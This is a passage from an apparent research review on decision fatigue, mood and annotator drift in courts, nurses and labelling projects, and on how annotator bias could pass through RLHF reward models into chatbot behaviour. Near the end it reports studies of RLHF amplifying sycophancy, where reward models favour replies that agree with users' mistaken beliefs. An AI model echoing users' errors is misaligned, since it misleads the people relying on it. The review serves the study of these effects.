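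The paper describes a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, but the urgency scale runs only from 0 to 4. If fatigue can only raise ratings, this prior gives a 69% probability to increases of more than four points, which are impossible. Such a wide prior does little harm when estimating the size of an effect, because the data soon outweigh it, but it strongly biases a Bayes factor towards no effect. Even an estimate three standard errors above zero, normally strong evidence of an effect, would have produced a Bayes factor slightly favouring no effect.

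The published estimates are enough to work out what a more realistic prior would give. The nurses at the end of their shift rated calls 0.071 points more urgent, with a standard error of 0.038, so the estimate lies *z* = 1.87 standard errors above zero. For a normal prior with standard deviation *τ*, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect in either direction is

*BF = [SE / √(SE² + τ²)] × exp[(z² / 2) × τ² / (SE² + τ²)]*

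Multiplying this by twice the probability that the effect is positive (here about 97%) gives the factor for an increase. With *τ* = 10, the result is 0.042, close to the published 0.045, so the formula reproduces the paper's calculation.

Andersson and colleagues had planned the study to detect a d of 0.2, half the size of the effect among surgeons and equal to about 0.28 points on the urgency scale. With *τ* = 0.28, the formula gives 0.74. The factor for an increase is about 1.4, which means the data are 1.4 times more probable if fatigue raises urgency by amounts of roughly 0.28 points than if it has no effect. That is practically no evidence either way, whereas the paper reports 22 to 1 against an effect.

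The same recalculation still favours no effect in the other three tests, by about 2 to 1 for usual ratings in the shift comparison, 10 to 1 for usual ratings around breaks and 14 to 1 for urgency around breaks. Under the plan, the researchers could reject a prediction only if the evidence favoured no effect by more than 5 to 1 in both of its tests and by more than 10 to 1 in at least one. With the narrower prior, they could reject neither prediction, and the study's overall verdict would change from "no support" to "inconclusive".

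Other reasonable priors give different results. The researchers' planning simulations used a prior much narrower than the one in the final analysis, though wider than a d of 0.2. With that prior, the Bayes factor in the main urgency test would be roughly 3 to 1 against an effect. The published Bayes factors for the break comparisons match a prior with a standard deviation of 1 rather than the stated 10, so the paper may not have used the same prior throughout.

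The intervals are a better guide because they barely depend on the prior. In the shift comparison, they exclude effects much above a d of 0.1 (an odds ratio of about 1.20) for both outcomes. At that upper limit, a nurse near the end of a shift would rate about one call in seven a step higher than a fresh nurse would, compared with one in 14 at the actual estimate. Halving the rate of surgery, as in the 2019 study, would be a far larger change. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow, though, because the analysis assumed that a long shift affected every nurse equally.

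The researchers did not ask the nurses how tired they were, and a nurse who arrived at 2 p.m. after a bad night may have been more tired than a colleague who had been working since morning. They also inferred breaks from gaps between calls, but nurses may have spent some of those gaps on paperwork, which would hide any benefit of rest. Finally, the nurses used a decision-support system that guided them through the symptoms, which could have kept their ratings steady even when they were tired.

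The two tests measured shifts in a particular direction, not whether the ratings were right. If tired nurses had rated some calls too high and just as many too low, the average urgency rating would not have changed. The study is more informative about consistent bias than about accuracy. The nurses were also trained professionals who knew that a mistake could harm a caller. An annotator choosing between two chatbot replies may have less reason to keep trying at the end of a long day.

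### Courts after the parole study

The 2011 parole study reported that favorable rulings fell steeply and then recovered after meals. Later researchers have found much smaller declines in other courts, or the opposite trend.

Shroff and Vamvourellis (2023), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, analysed 96,318 arraignments in a large American city between 2010 and 2015. An arraignment is a defendant's first court appearance after arrest. The judge either releases the defendant without conditions or, in most other cases, sets bail, which few defendants in this court could pay on the spot. The 41 judges worked eight-hour shifts with one scheduled meal break.

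The court generally heard defendants in order of arrest rather than at random, and they had to appear within 24 hours of arrest. Some kinds of case were more common at certain times of day. Release rates fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 a.m., but the proportion of serious charges and the type of defence lawyer also changed over the day.

To allow for this, Shroff and Vamvourellis combined a model of when different cases come up with a model of how judges decide them. The resulting estimates are reliable if either model is right, provided the data include every relevant difference between cases. The adjusted release rate fell by about six percentage points between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., and by a similar amount between 6 p.m. and the dinner break. It did not fall in the sessions after lunch or after dinner, although the judges had been working longer by then.

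The lunch break provides a cleaner test. Lunch came at a fixed time, judges generally did not know what the next case involved, and defendants in the half-hours on either side had similar records and charges, so whether a case came just before or just after lunch was close to random. The release rate was 0.5 percentage points higher after lunch, with an interval from 2 points lower to 3 points higher. A recovery close to the size of the one in the parole study would have been obvious.

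Shroff and Vamvourellis also checked whether tired judges simply granted prosecutors' requests. In the 39,157 cases with a recorded request, judges' agreement with prosecutors neither rose steadily during sessions nor changed significantly after lunch. This is a weaker test, because agreeing with the prosecutor may not have been the easy option. When prosecutors asked for bail, judges released the defendant without conditions more than 40% of the time.

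Release depended more on the judge than on the hour. For identical cases, the judges' release rates had a standard deviation of almost ten percentage points, compared with a fall of six points before a meal. Shroff and Vamvourellis nevertheless believe that decision fatigue is real, because so many careful studies in other fields have found it. This argument is weakened because many of those studies cannot separate the effect of tired decision-makers from a change in cases. Choudhury and Saravanan list "erroneous decisions" among the effects of decision fatigue in this court, although Shroff and Vamvourellis never measured whether a decision was wrong.

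In a much smaller study, *Tired Judges?*, Torres and Williams (2022) examined 284 bail decisions by two judges in New Jersey. They found some evidence that fatigue affected the amount of bail and how much the judges engaged with defendants, but none that it affected departures from prosecutors' recommendations. With only two judges and 34 sessions, one judge's habits could easily influence the overall result.

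In *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects*, Plonsky, Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed 386,109 decisions by American immigration judges on asylum requests and 20,796 jury decisions from an 18th-century London criminal court. In both, decisions became more lenient later in the sequence, and the effect persisted across breaks. If tired judges refuse requests because refusal is the default, asylum decisions should instead have become harsher, and a break should have reversed the trend.

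Plonsky and colleagues suggest that people want their decisions to look consistent. The more cases a judge has decided, the more earlier rulings a new one could contradict. The judge may therefore start to favour whichever side is more likely to challenge a ruling and expose the contradiction. This explanation also predicts a stronger effect among experienced decision-makers, which the researchers found. But Meier and colleagues note that the asylum judges decided at most about five cases a day. That may be too few to tire anyone, so these data are more useful for showing that order can matter without fatigue than for testing what happens after 20 cases.

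A decision can also depend on the one before it. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015), in *Decision-Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires were more likely to decide one way if their previous decision had gone the other. They attribute this to the mistaken belief that a run of similar outcomes must soon end. The tendency was stronger after longer runs and when people had less incentive to be accurate. An annotator who has just picked the left-hand reply four times might likewise look for a reason to pick the right-hand one, whether or not they are tired.

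The best support for the 2011 finding still comes from the same Israeli parole boards. Meier and colleagues collected 2,360 newer cases but could use only about a third of them, so their analysis was smaller than the original. They found a decline of 1.4 percentage points per case, with an interval from about 0.8 to 2.0. Over ten cases, that would be a fall of roughly 8 to 20 points, which is large for someone waiting to leave prison.

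Together, the court studies undermine most of the original claim that judges in general become drastically harsher until they eat. There is good evidence that leniency declined moderately on the Israeli boards, but nobody has tested whether fatigue caused it. In the American city, the decline was smaller, appeared in only half of the sessions and did not reverse after lunch.

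## What has been measured about fatigue and mood in annotators?

Researchers have followed annotators through sessions, days and series of batches, and have often found that their labels change. The largest study, from Microsoft, is *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), which analysed scores from the paid judges who rate search results for Bing. Smaller studies cover offensive tweets, the sentiment of tweets and irritating phrases in research papers. Together, the studies give good evidence that labels vary with time, but none measured how tired or unhappy annotators were as they worked. The four main studies also differ in what was decided by chance, which limits the explanations each can rule out.

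| Study | Annotators | Task | What was random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Several hundred trained judges | Scoring web pages for a search query | Order, among the items available at the time |
| *Annotation Sensitivity* | 917 crowdworkers | Marking tweets as hateful or offensive | Which of five task layouts each person got |
| *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* | 3 students | Labelling the sentiment of 3,565 tweets | Nothing reported |
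| *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* | 2 researchers | Judging whether 1,000 uses of "rather than" were annoying | Order, separately for each annotator |

### Search ratings around the clock

Bing's judges rated each web page on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 100. Microsoft had trained the judges, audited their work and paid them by the hour, so they gained little by rushing.

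Scores at 2 p.m. local time were almost two points above the overall average, while judges working between 2 and 6 a.m. gave much lower scores. The pattern remained after a statistical model adjusted for each judge's usual generosity, so stricter judges working at night do not fully explain it. Scores also varied by up to about two points with the day of the week. American judges were much more generous at weekends, and Spanish judges gave very low scores on Mondays.

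Each step on the scale is worth 25 points, so a two-point rise means about one label in 12 moved up a step. That change is small for a single page, but two versions of a search engine usually differ by only a few points. If judges rated one version before dawn and the other after lunch, the timing could decide which one looked better.

Thomas and colleagues also looked at changes within sessions, which they defined as runs of labels with no break longer than an hour. Scores rose by 1.09 points per hour, equivalent to one label in 23 moving up a step. Consecutive scores became more alike, and judges spent less time on each page. The researchers think fatigue is the most likely explanation, because a tired judge may find it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check it. They concede that the interface may have made the good scores easier to click.

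Taken together, the results make fatigue a less convincing explanation. Judges became more generous as a session went on, but they were harshest in the small hours, when most people are sleepiest. The researchers link the low scores at night to mood, and they suspect that tiredness or hunger among judges also lowered scores at the start of a religious festival. Tiredness over a session and lack of sleep could have opposite effects, but nobody had predicted that or measured either one. As with the studies of doctors, it is easy to find an explanation once the direction of the change is known.

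The queue may also have contributed. The order was random only among the items available when a judge was working, so the pages available at 3 a.m. may have differed from those at 2 p.m. Time in a session also rises with time of day, as it did for the Swedish nurses, so judges who are more generous after lunch could produce the same trend.

The festival provides a better test, because the researchers collected labels again afterwards. A quality measure that normally varied by about 0.1 points from day to day had dropped by nearly 1.5, mostly because of judges in a few countries. The judging system and workload had not changed. The scores returned to normal with the new labels, which suggests that the drop came from the judges rather than the search results. But the festival also brought fasting, holidays and different working hours, and the researchers did not interview the judges.

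Earlier labels can also affect later ones even when annotators aren't tired. In sessions that began with a "perfect" label, later "perfect" labels were 47% more common than usual. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to *anchoring*, the tendency to judge things relative to an earlier reference point, but a generous judge or a queue full of easy queries could produce a similar pattern. The experiments they review also found effects in opposite directions. In one, judges who first saw twenty good documents became harsher, while in another, a perfect first document made a second "perfect" more likely.

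The researchers also report a bias towards the left-hand side. That would matter for preference labels if a platform always put the same model's reply on the left. If the platform shuffles the sides, the bias adds random errors but doesn't favour any kind of reply.

The Bing data therefore support the claim that labels vary with time, and the labels shift in consistent directions by hour and within sessions. The data do not establish that an annotator's state causes these shifts. The labels are also scores for single pages, and such scores can all rise without changing which of two pages scores higher.

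### Changes within a short task

Annotators can change their labels over much shorter periods. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Beck, Stephanie Eckman and others, in which annotators became significantly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they completed more annotations, though the effect was small.

Tired annotators might miss offensive content or stop bothering to flag it. A rude tweet may also seem mild after several vicious ones, the kind of contrast that the annotator of Estonian texts noticed. Annotators may also learn during the first few items how strictly to apply the definitions. All three would lower the rate over time, so the trend alone is not enough to tell them apart.

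The experiment in *Annotation Sensitivity* is more informative because the researchers randomly assigned annotators to different task layouts. Each annotator judged whether each of up to 50 tweets was hateful and whether it was offensive. Some answered both questions on one screen. Others answered them on separate screens for each tweet, or answered one question for all their tweets before going through them again for the other. All five groups covered the same 3,000 tweets.

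| Layout | Labelled hateful | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Tweet by tweet, hateful first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Tweet by tweet, offensive first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hateful, then all for offensive | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hateful | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The last two rows offer a rough test of fatigue, because people reached the second question only after judging all their tweets once. The offensive share was 4.6 percentage points lower when its question came second than when it came first, and the hateful share was 1.7 points lower.

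The tweet-by-tweet layouts help separate fatigue from question order because they spread both questions evenly over the session. The share of tweets labeled hateful was still 1.4 points lower when the hate speech question came second, so question order could explain nearly all of the 1.7-point drop. Question order does not explain the drop for offensive language, since tweets were labeled offensive no less often when that question came second on each tweet.

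Fatigue could account for the 4.6 points, but the people in that group had also just seen the same tweets and flagged a third of them as hateful, so some may have felt they had already reported the worst ones. The researchers mention fatigue only as a possible explanation for a related result, that models predicted this group's offensive labels less well than those from people who had answered the question about offensiveness first.

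An earlier experiment found that question order can have a much larger effect, even when the questions are seconds apart and annotators have no time to get tired. According to *Annotation Sensitivity*, annotators in that study labelled 46.6% of tweets hateful when they were asked about hatefulness first, but only 39.3% when they had just judged whether the same tweet was offensive.

The 2023 study is also one of the few to test how labels affect the models trained on them. The researchers trained separate language models on the labels from each layout. The models differed in accuracy and in some of their predictions, so the way people collect labels can affect a model. If each model had learned its annotators' particular habits, it should have done better on test labels from its own layout than on labels from the others, but the models did not. The researchers varied the layout rather than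 fatigue, so the study does not show whether labels from tired people would have a similar effect.

### Tired annotators in a simulation

*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning*, a master's thesis from the University of Coimbra, proposes software that chooses an annotator for each item based on past accuracy, current mood and fatigue. In the results, taking mood and fatigue into account reduced labelling errors.

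The annotators in the thesis are simulated, however, and the author assumed how much mood and fatigue affect them. Each extra point of mood on a ten-point scale raises an annotator's accuracy by 6%. The author based this figure on research that found happier people were 12% more productive, allowing that some of the gain may have been in speed rather than accuracy. Simulated fatigue begins after 50 labels and increases with every 20 more. Each level of fatigue lowers performance by 2% in one set of tests and 4% in another.

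Software that has data on which simulated annotators are tired will naturally choose better than software that doesn't. The thesis can show how useful such data would be if the assumptions were right, but it provides no evidence that real annotators behave this way. It also models mistakes in general, without a bias toward a particular kind of answer.

None of the studies in the table randomly assigned people to label while tired or rested, in a good or bad mood, or after distressing or neutral material, and none asked people to choose between chatbot replies. The closest earlier evidence on such choices comes from the comparison of rating formats with five people per format, which tracked quality over time but did not manipulate anyone's state.

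### What agreement statistics can detect

Annotation projects often monitor quality by checking whether people give the same item the same label. They usually adjust for the agreement that guessing would produce:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A κ (kappa) of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Versions of kappa estimate chance agreement differently. Cohen's kappa uses how often each annotator gave each label, while Randolph's assumes that guessing annotators would use all the labels equally often.

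The choice of formula matters a great deal when one label is rare, as in the study of "rather than" in research papers. Its two annotators judged 989 uses of the phrase, not counting garbled text. One found 91 annoying and the other 66, but only 19 annoyed both. They still agreed on 88% of all uses, because neither minded most of them. Cohen's kappa for these labels is 0.18, which is low. Randolph's formula gives 0.76, which counts as "excellent" under its own conventions.

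More importantly, agreement rates don't measure which reply annotators favor. Suppose two annotators independently choose between warm and brisk replies, and each picks the warm one half the time. They will agree on 50% of items. If distress makes both pick the warm reply 60% of the time, a shift of ten percentage points, their agreement will rise slightly to 52%, because both will choose warm on 36% of items and brisk on 16%.

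A project that monitors agreement can still miss annotator-state bias that affects everyone in the same way, because a shared bias would not be expected to lower agreement. A fall in agreement is a reason to look for errors or diverging standards.

### Falling agreement among three students

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* reports one of the steepest falls in agreement between annotators. Three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labelled tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets. Randolph's kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means about 94% of pairs of labels matched in the first batch and 68% in the last.

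The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, 0.80 for the 506 labelled between a minute and a day apart, and 0.65 for the 2,148 with longer gaps. The researchers suggest that people who label at the same time share a context, including similar energy levels and ideas about borderline cases.

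Ordinary changes in each person's state would not produce this pattern. If one student's tiredness were unrelated to another's, they would be no more likely to be in the same condition when labelling at the same moment than when labelling a week apart. Something must have linked the three labels. A shared mood could have done so, but there are simpler possibilities.

One possibility is that the students conferred or copied. They agreed almost completely on the 901 tweets labelled within a minute. Their kappa of 0.98 implies that all three gave the same label to about 880 of them. Yet the researchers describe the boundary between negative and neutral tweets as ambiguous. In the study of annoying phrases, the two annotators repeated their own earlier labels only 76% and 84% of the time. The tasks are different, but three people working independently on ambiguous text would rarely agree so well.

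The timing is also odd. At 15 seconds per tweet, someone who works 10% faster than a colleague will be a minute ahead after 40 tweets. Students who started together and worked separately should have drifted several minutes apart in a batch of 500. But only 120 tweets had gaps between a minute and an hour, compared with 901 under a minute. Something seems to have kept the students at about the same point in the batch, which would happen if they worked through the tweets together.

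The labelling tool hid each student's labels from the others, and the researchers describe the work as independent. But they do not report checking for conferring or copying, and the tool could not stop students in the same room from talking. The published timestamps would allow a partial test. If two students labelled a tweet at about the same time and the third labelled it a day later, conferring should produce near-perfect agreement between the first two and ordinary agreement with the third.

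The researchers recommend shared online sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets at once. If the high agreement came from conversation, such sessions would raise kappa without necessarily making the labels more accurate.

The time gap may also just reflect which batch a tweet was in, because the average gap grew from less than a day in the first two batches to weeks in the last. The tweets labelled together therefore probably came mostly from early batches, and any other difference between batches would also look like an effect of timing.

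The later batches may have contained harder tweets. The researchers found that agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length, or with whether software had identified Setswana as its most likely language. They conclude that the tweets were not the problem, and that relabelling them on a better schedule would probably raise agreement substantially. But neither measure captures irony or indirect criticism, which the researchers themselves blame for confusion between negative and neutral. They also do not report how they sorted tweets into batches. If they sorted by date or topic, the later batches could have been full of ambiguous tweets from a political argument.

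Their description of the errors does not settle this. They write in one passage that confusion between negative and neutral grew in the late batches, and in another that it was stable while confusion increased across all pairs of labels. More confusion between one difficult pair of labels could easily come from harder tweets, whereas a general increase would point more towards carelessness.

**Changed standards.** The written guidelines required students to label factual statements about bad events as neutral and explicit criticism as negative. The researchers report no changes to these rules. But the students had discussed their disagreements during training, and their shared understanding could have faded over ten weeks, leaving each student with a slightly different boundary between the two labels.

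The schedule makes fatigue from labelling a hard explanation to support. At the median speeds reported, all seven batches would take each person less than 20 hours, spread over those ten weeks. The last batch took a month but needed only a little over an hour of labelling. The students also split the later batches into more sessions with longer rests, so agreement was lowest when they had the most breaks. They may have been bored or exhausted by their exams, but nobody measured either.

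The longer runs of identical labels are also weaker evidence of autopilot than they seem. If labels come in random order, the average run depends only on how common each label is:

*average run length = 1 / (1 − sum of the squared label shares)*

The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which would give an average run of 1.62 identical labels without any autopilot. Three equally common labels would give 1.5, and a mix of 60%, 30% and 10% would give 1.85. A change in the mix of labels could therefore produce about the rise observed, from around 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. To detect autopilot, researchers would have to compare the runs in each batch with those in a shuffled version of the same labels.

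The Setswana study is good evidence that agreement can collapse during a project while agreement for the whole dataset still looks good (kappa was 0.76). It does not show that the students' labels shifted in a consistent direction, or that their state caused the decline.

### Random order and hidden repeats

The study of "rather than" used a simple design that can rule out several of these explanations. Its researchers told the annotators to go with their reaction, so the label is close to a record of mood. If an annotator's state strongly affects any label, it should affect this one.

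The software shuffled the items separately for each annotator and hid which paper they came from. The annotators labelled two batches of 500 items on different days. In each batch, 40 items from early in an annotator's order appeared again later, unmarked as repeats.

Because the examples are shuffled, a steady rise in "annoying" labels within a batch cannot come from a queue that put the worst examples last. Hidden repeats keep the text the same, so any change in the label must come from the annotator or the context. If labels change equally in both directions, the annotator is inconsistent but has not become stricter overall. Splitting the work over different days helps distinguish a change during a batch, which might be fatigue, from a change between batches.

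The first annotator felt increasingly annoyed by the phrase with repeated exposure, but the labels did not show this. Across successive fifths of the work, this annotator labeled 6%, 11%, 10%, 12% and 8% of items annoying. The hidden repeats did not show an increase either, since the few changes to and from "annoying" nearly cancelled out.

The second annotator's rate was flat within each batch but jumped between them. The jump may be due to chance. The rate was 14 of 252 uses from recent papers in the first batch and 40 of 400 in the second, and chance would produce a difference that large roughly one time in 20. This annotator's "annoying" labels also tended to cluster in particular papers, which makes a chance difference even more likely.

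The hidden repeats could not have detected that jump, because both showings of an item fell within the same batch. Repeating some first-batch items in the second would have tested it directly. The repeats were also too few to detect a modest drift. Only seven of the first annotator's repeats and two of the second's changed to or from "annoying". For the first annotator, all seven would have had to change in the same direction for the drift to be statistically significant.

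A later set of labels, which mixed uses from other recent papers with passages written by AI models, gives a hint about whether annotators drift together. For the recent papers, the first annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 11.5% to 17.9%, while the second's fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The fall could be chance, and the different mix of items may have affected both rates. But the two annotators did not become harsher together, as they would have under the correlated-bias hypothesis if shared conditions had strained them both.

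The study had only two annotators, both of them authors who expected recent papers to be more annoying, so it provides little evidence about annotators in general. It does show that the design works and that an annotator's sense of having changed can be a poor guide to whether the labels changed.

### Inconsistent preferences

Preference datasets often don't deliberately give annotators the same item twice, so researchers have to look for similar items that the same person happened to rate. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PRISM, which contains scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, which contains harm ratings. They counted a person's scores for two similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

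In PRISM, 19.9% of the pairs of similar prompts met that threshold, and 103 annotators, about a quarter of those with such pairs, had at least one. In PluriHarms, at least one annotator was inconsistent on each of the 14 pairs, and 91% of the annotators had at least one inconsistency. The 91% figure may exaggerate how inconsistent they were. If everyone rated all 14 pairs, a 16% chance of inconsistency on each would be enough for 91% of people to have at least one. Some of the paired prompts were also similar rather than identical, so a different score could reflect a real difference between them.

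Ghafouri and colleagues argue that measuring preferences is a social science problem because survey researchers have dealt with unstable answers for decades. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave practically unrelated answers when asked the same policy question at different times. He attributed this to their having no settled opinion, and the term "non-attitudes" comes from that work.

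People can also form a real preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. An annotator might focus on the accuracy of a reply on Monday and on its tone on Tuesday. The wording of the task or the order of the replies could have the same effect, and some labels change by mistake. Annotator state is another possible cause, and we can't tell from the size of a change which cause was responsible.

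The effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators has the same limitation. As described earlier, removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so the choice of annotators can determine which content counts as harmful. But removing annotators at random can also flip close verdicts. If 52 of 100 annotators call a prompt harmful, dropping 30 at random would reverse the majority about one time in five.

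In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators also gave lower harm ratings on average, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But these annotators may have had different views, understood the scale differently or paid less attention throughout, and none of these explanations requires a change in their state.

Consistent answers don't prove that annotators are unaffected, either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeated items cannot detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because that person will give the same answer every time. Repeated items can also miss a lasting state, since an annotator who remains distressed throughout a six-week project might choose the warmer reply whenever a pair comes up, and every hidden repeat would match.

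## How large would a state effect have to be to change a trained model?

Nobody has measured how far fatigue or distress shifts people's choices between chatbot replies. But we can work out how large a shift would have to be to change a model, and earlier research gives some idea of which sizes are realistic. A shift of two or three percentage points across all the labels could be enough if developers train hard against the reward model. With gentler training, the same shift would hardly be noticeable in the model's replies.

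### When an effect is too large to believe

The fall in the parole study was so large that its size became an argument against the explanation. Glöckner's d of 1.96 comes from the odds of a favourable ruling, which fell from 65 to 35 at the start of a session to 5 to 95 at the end, an odds ratio of 35. A standard formula converts one measure into the other:

*ln(odds ratio) = 1.81 × d*

The formula treats each ruling as the result of a hidden score that either passes a threshold or doesn't. It assumes the scores follow a bell-shaped (logistic) curve with a standard deviation of 1.81, so dividing the shift by 1.81 expresses it in standard deviations.

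Lakens, a psychologist, argued in a 2017 blog post that if hunger had such a large effect, everyone would already know about it. Young Dutch men are about 13 centimetres taller than young Dutch women, which is also a d of about 2, and people notice that difference without statistics. If hunger affected people that strongly, society would fall into "minor chaos every day at 11:45", and doctors would not schedule surgery before lunch. Lakens also searched a large review of social psychology for effects close to 2. Most were almost true by definition, such as the finding that personality traits are stable over time (d = 1.76).

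Lakens concluded that researchers should dismiss the parole finding unless someone could explain how such a large effect arose. But the size of the effect is a reason to doubt that hunger caused it, not a reason to doubt the data. A sorted queue or the timing of breaks can produce a steep fall in favorable rulings without any strong psychological effect. An annotation project that finds a large difference between early and late labels should therefore check how its queue was ordered before attributing the difference to annotators' moods.

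The comparison with height is imperfect because d also depends on how much the cases differ. If every case were close to the borderline, a slight change in a judge's standards would reverse most rulings and produce a huge d. Parole cases probably vary too much for hunger to produce a huge d this way. But annotators often compare two replies that are almost equally good, so a mild shift in taste could change many of their choices.

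### From labels to rewards

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), the two researchers who proposed the annotator-state hypothesis, trace the route from labels to model in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Suppose annotators compare a warm reply with a brisk one, and rested annotators choose the warm one with probability *p₀*. A fraction *f* of the labels comes from strained annotators, for whom the probability is higher by *δ*. The overall probability is then

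*p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ*

If rested annotators choose the warm response half the time, strain raises that rate by 15 percentage points, and a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators, then 53% of all choices are warm. Correlation among annotators affects how precisely this average can be estimated from a given number of labels, but not the average itself.

The reward model then turns the choices into scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual assumption in this kind of training, the gap between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds:

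*reward gap = ln[p / (1 − p)]*

The gap is 0 when annotators split evenly and 0.12 when 53% choose the warm reply, so strain has given the warm reply a bonus of 0.12. A real reward model fits many pairs at once, so it will only approximate this figure. But if strained annotators favour warmth across many pairs, the model can learn to reward warmth in general.

The fraction *f* can be much larger than it first appears. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that adding a small amount of biased data (less than 1%) to a debiased preference dataset gave reward models strong preferences for particular formats, which language models then exploited. One possible reason is that only some labels provide evidence about a given pattern. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 labels are biased towards bold text, and only 2,000 of the others compare a bold reply with a plain one. The biased labels are 1% of the dataset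 but a third of the evidence about bold text. Labels on conversations about distress could likewise largely determine how the model answers people in distress, even if they were a small part of the dataset.

### From rewards to replies

When developers train the language model on these rewards, they penalize it for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a number, *λ*, multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities for possible replies differ. The larger *λ* is, the less the rewards change the model.

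If training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, each reply's new probability is proportional to

*original probability × exp(reward / λ)*

A bonus of 0.12 therefore multiplies the odds of the warm reply, relative to the brisk one, by exp(0.12/λ). With λ = 1, the factor is 1.13, the same as odds of 53 to 47, so the model reproduces the shift in the labels. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 3.3. A model that would otherwise give the warm reply half the time gives it 77% of the time, and one that would otherwise give it 10% of the time gives it 27% of the time.

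Other rewards can outweigh the bonus for warmth. If 60% of annotators prefer a reply because it is more accurate, its advantage is 0.41, more than three times that bonus, so a brisk, accurate reply would still score higher than a warm, inaccurate one. But a model can often write a reply that is both accurate and warm, so training can add warmth without giving up much else.

Published values of λ are hard to compare. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open models, reports trying values from 0.01 to 0.1 in reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a value of 5, but for a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. This version in effect divides λ by the length of each reply, so for replies of 500 tokens (words or parts of words), a value of 5 works like 0.01 in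 ordinary DPO. The scale of the rewards also matters, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ.

### What the formula leaves out

With λ = 0.01, the formula would multiply the odds of the warm reply by more than 160,000. Real training is very unlikely to produce so large a change, because the formula describes an ideal end point and developers usually stop earlier. *Olmo 3* reports that performance improved with more preference tuning up to a point and then declined.

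In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the same route for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They point out that the ideal case assumes unlimited preference data and exact optimisation. Real reward models learn from limited data, and training can exploit their errors in ways unrelated to the annotators.

The formula also compares only two replies, while a model's general warmth depends on everything it might write. Suppose half of the original model's replies are warm and half are brisk. Every warm reply has a reward of 0.12. One brisk reply in ten is outstanding, with a reward of 1.5, and the rest score slightly below zero, so brisk replies average zero. With λ = 1, the share of warm replies falls from 50% to 48%, even though their average reward is higher, because training makes the few outstanding brisk ones much more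 likely. Without the 0.12 bonus, the share would have fallen to 45%. The bias has made the model warmer than it would have been, but someone who compared the model before and after training would see it become less warm.

Shapira and colleagues tested how reward scores affect a model's behaviour. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. On about 30 to 40% of these prompts, publicly available reward models gave agreeing replies a higher average score. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. With more replies to choose from, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average score, and less common on the others. The average reward therefore predicted the direction of the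 change, at least for sycophancy.

A small human preference is harder to connect to a large change in a real model. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.2 before and after preference learning and other fine-tuning. The tuned version used the verb "underscore" about 29 times as often when continuing scientific abstracts. They then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between pairs of abstracts. After they excluded nearly half of the ratings, 52.4% of the remaining choices favoured the abstract with more of the words the tuned model overused.

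This looks like a slight preference that training magnified. Under the ideal formula, a λ of about 0.03 would turn odds of 52.4 to 47.6 into a 29-fold increase. But participants compared whole abstracts that differed in many words, so the preference for any single word was probably much weaker. In pairs with "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words only 46.6% of the time.

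The evidence for the preference itself is also weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treated all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated about 19 pairs and there were only 30 pairs. They also ran a regression that allowed for differences between people and pairs, but they tested its average against zero instead of 50%. The regression's figures give a 95% interval of about 49 to 56%, which is compatible with no preference.

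### Are the assumed shifts realistic?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use illustrative shifts of 10 and 15 percentage points among strained annotators and say that these values need empirical support. They do not compare the shifts with measured effects, but the conversion formula allows a rough comparison. From an even split, a 10-point shift corresponds to a d of about 0.22 and a 15-point shift to a d of about 0.34. The table assumes that strained annotators supply a fifth of the labels.

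| d among strained annotators | Their share of warm choices | Share across all labels | Change in the model's odds, λ = 1 | Change in the model's odds, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.3% | 50.5% | × 1.02 | × 1.20 |
| 0.10 | 54.5% | 50.9% | × 1.04 | × 1.44 |
| 0.22 | 60% | 52% | × 1.08 | × 2.2 |
| 0.34 | 65% | 53% | × 1.13 | × 3.3 |

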